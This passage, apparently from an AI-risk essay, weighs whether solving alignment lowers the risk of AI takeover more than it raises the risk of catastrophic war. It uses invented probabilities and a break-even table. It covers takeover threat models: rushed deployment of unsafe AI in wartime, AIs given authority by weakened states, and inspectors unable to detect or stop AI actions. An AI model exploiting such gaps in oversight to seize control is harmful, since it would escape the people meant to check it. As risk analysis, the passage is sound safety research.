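The third matters most for takeover. It is that small wars increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI, and Kempkey and colleagues proposed three ways this could happen:

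- Governments and armed groups in a hurry deploy AI before anyone has made it safe.
- States that are short of officials and officers give AI more information, authority and freedom to act.
- Inspectors can't see what is happening in a war zone, can't tell whether an AI caused it, or can't get in to stop it.

They called this hypothesis the most speculative of the three and didn't try to quantify it. They listed four main uncertainties: whether making AI safe reduces its performance much, whether leaders at war would choose reliable weapons over powerful ones, whether AI strengthens or weakens institutions, and how widely leaders believe that adopting military AI early brings a decisive advantage. The whole argument also depends on weaker states and armed groups obtaining very capable AI. They found the usual assumption poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism, and regarded loss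 of control as a question for further research. Since they did not estimate the risk from great-power war, they could not compare it with the risk from loss of control.

The first uncertainty bears directly on alignment. If alignment is quick, an army at war has a strong reason to do it, since a weapon that ignores orders could ruin a campaign. If it takes months, the army may not wait. Suppose a government thinks it has a 60% chance of losing a war if it spends six months testing its AI and a 40% chance if it uses the AI now. If it considers takeover no worse than defeat, it should accept up to a 20% risk that the AI will take over. The government makes this decision even though the rest of the world would lose far more from a takeover than from that government's defeat.

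A weakened society might also be easier to take over. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how the harms from AI could reinforce one another. AIs that serve narrow groups might compete so fiercely that they end up in wars that leave even the winners worse off. Institutions busy with several crises would be slower to notice a takeover attempt or agree on a response. If leaders had already handed much of their power to AIs, those AIs would need less ability and less ambition to take the rest. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly.

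### What alignment has to achieve

If solving intent alignment makes takeover less likely but war more likely, whether it is worthwhile depends on how large the two effects are. Nobody knows, so the figures here are invented. Suppose solving alignment cuts the risk of takeover from 20% to 5% but raises the risk of a catastrophic war from 3% to 8%. If the two never happen together, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 23% to 13%.

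Alignment cuts the risk of takeover by 15 percentage points, so it would have to raise the risk of war by the same amount to cancel the benefit. The break-even point is therefore an 18% risk of war. In general, if a catastrophic war is w times as bad as a takeover, alignment is worthwhile when

the fall in takeover risk > w × the rise in war risk.

If alignment lowers the chance of takeover by 15 points and raises the chance of war by 5, it reduces the expected harm unless war is more than three times as bad as takeover. Most people would probably consider war less bad than takeover (w below 1), because a war usually leaves survivors who can start again, while a takeover may be permanent. But a war could be just as final if it killed everyone or left one ruler in control for good. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Bales counts a permanent dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe,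 along with extinction.

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions. It gives harm in points, each as bad as a 1% chance of takeover.

| Assumption | Harm without alignment | Harm with alignment | Risk of war at which alignment stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| War is as bad as takeover | 23 | 13 | 18% |
| War is half as bad | 21.5 | 9 | 33% |
| War is half as bad, but one in five catastrophic wars leads to takeover | 21.8 | 9.8 | 28% |
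| War is as bad as takeover, and smaller wars also raise takeover risk | 24 | 16 | 16% |

In the third row, four out of five catastrophic wars count as half a takeover and the fifth counts as a whole one, so the average is 0.6. For the last row, suppose that alignment also raises the chance of a serious but survivable war from 10% to 30%, and that such a war adds 10 percentage points to the risk of takeover because governments rush to deploy unsafe AI. The risk of takeover then falls from 21% to 8%, a drop of 13 points instead of 15. Both links between war and takeover reduce the benefit of alignment, but neither comes close to removing it.

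The starting risk of takeover makes a bigger difference. If Barnett is right that misaligned AIs would usually trade with people, 20% may be far too high. Suppose the risk of takeover is 6% without alignment and 2% with it, while the risk of war rises from 3% to 8%. Alignment then raises the total risk from 9% to 10%. The same could happen if governments that failed to solve alignment kept their unreliable AIs away from anything important, since this would also lower the risk of takeover without alignment. People who agree about how much alignment increases the risk of war can therefore disagree about whether it makes the world safer.

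The rise in the risk of war isn't fixed either. If governments used verified limits on surprise attacks to bring the risk of war back down from 8% to 4%, the total in the original example would fall from 13% to 9%. Giving up on alignment to avoid the extra risk of war would instead return the total to 23%.
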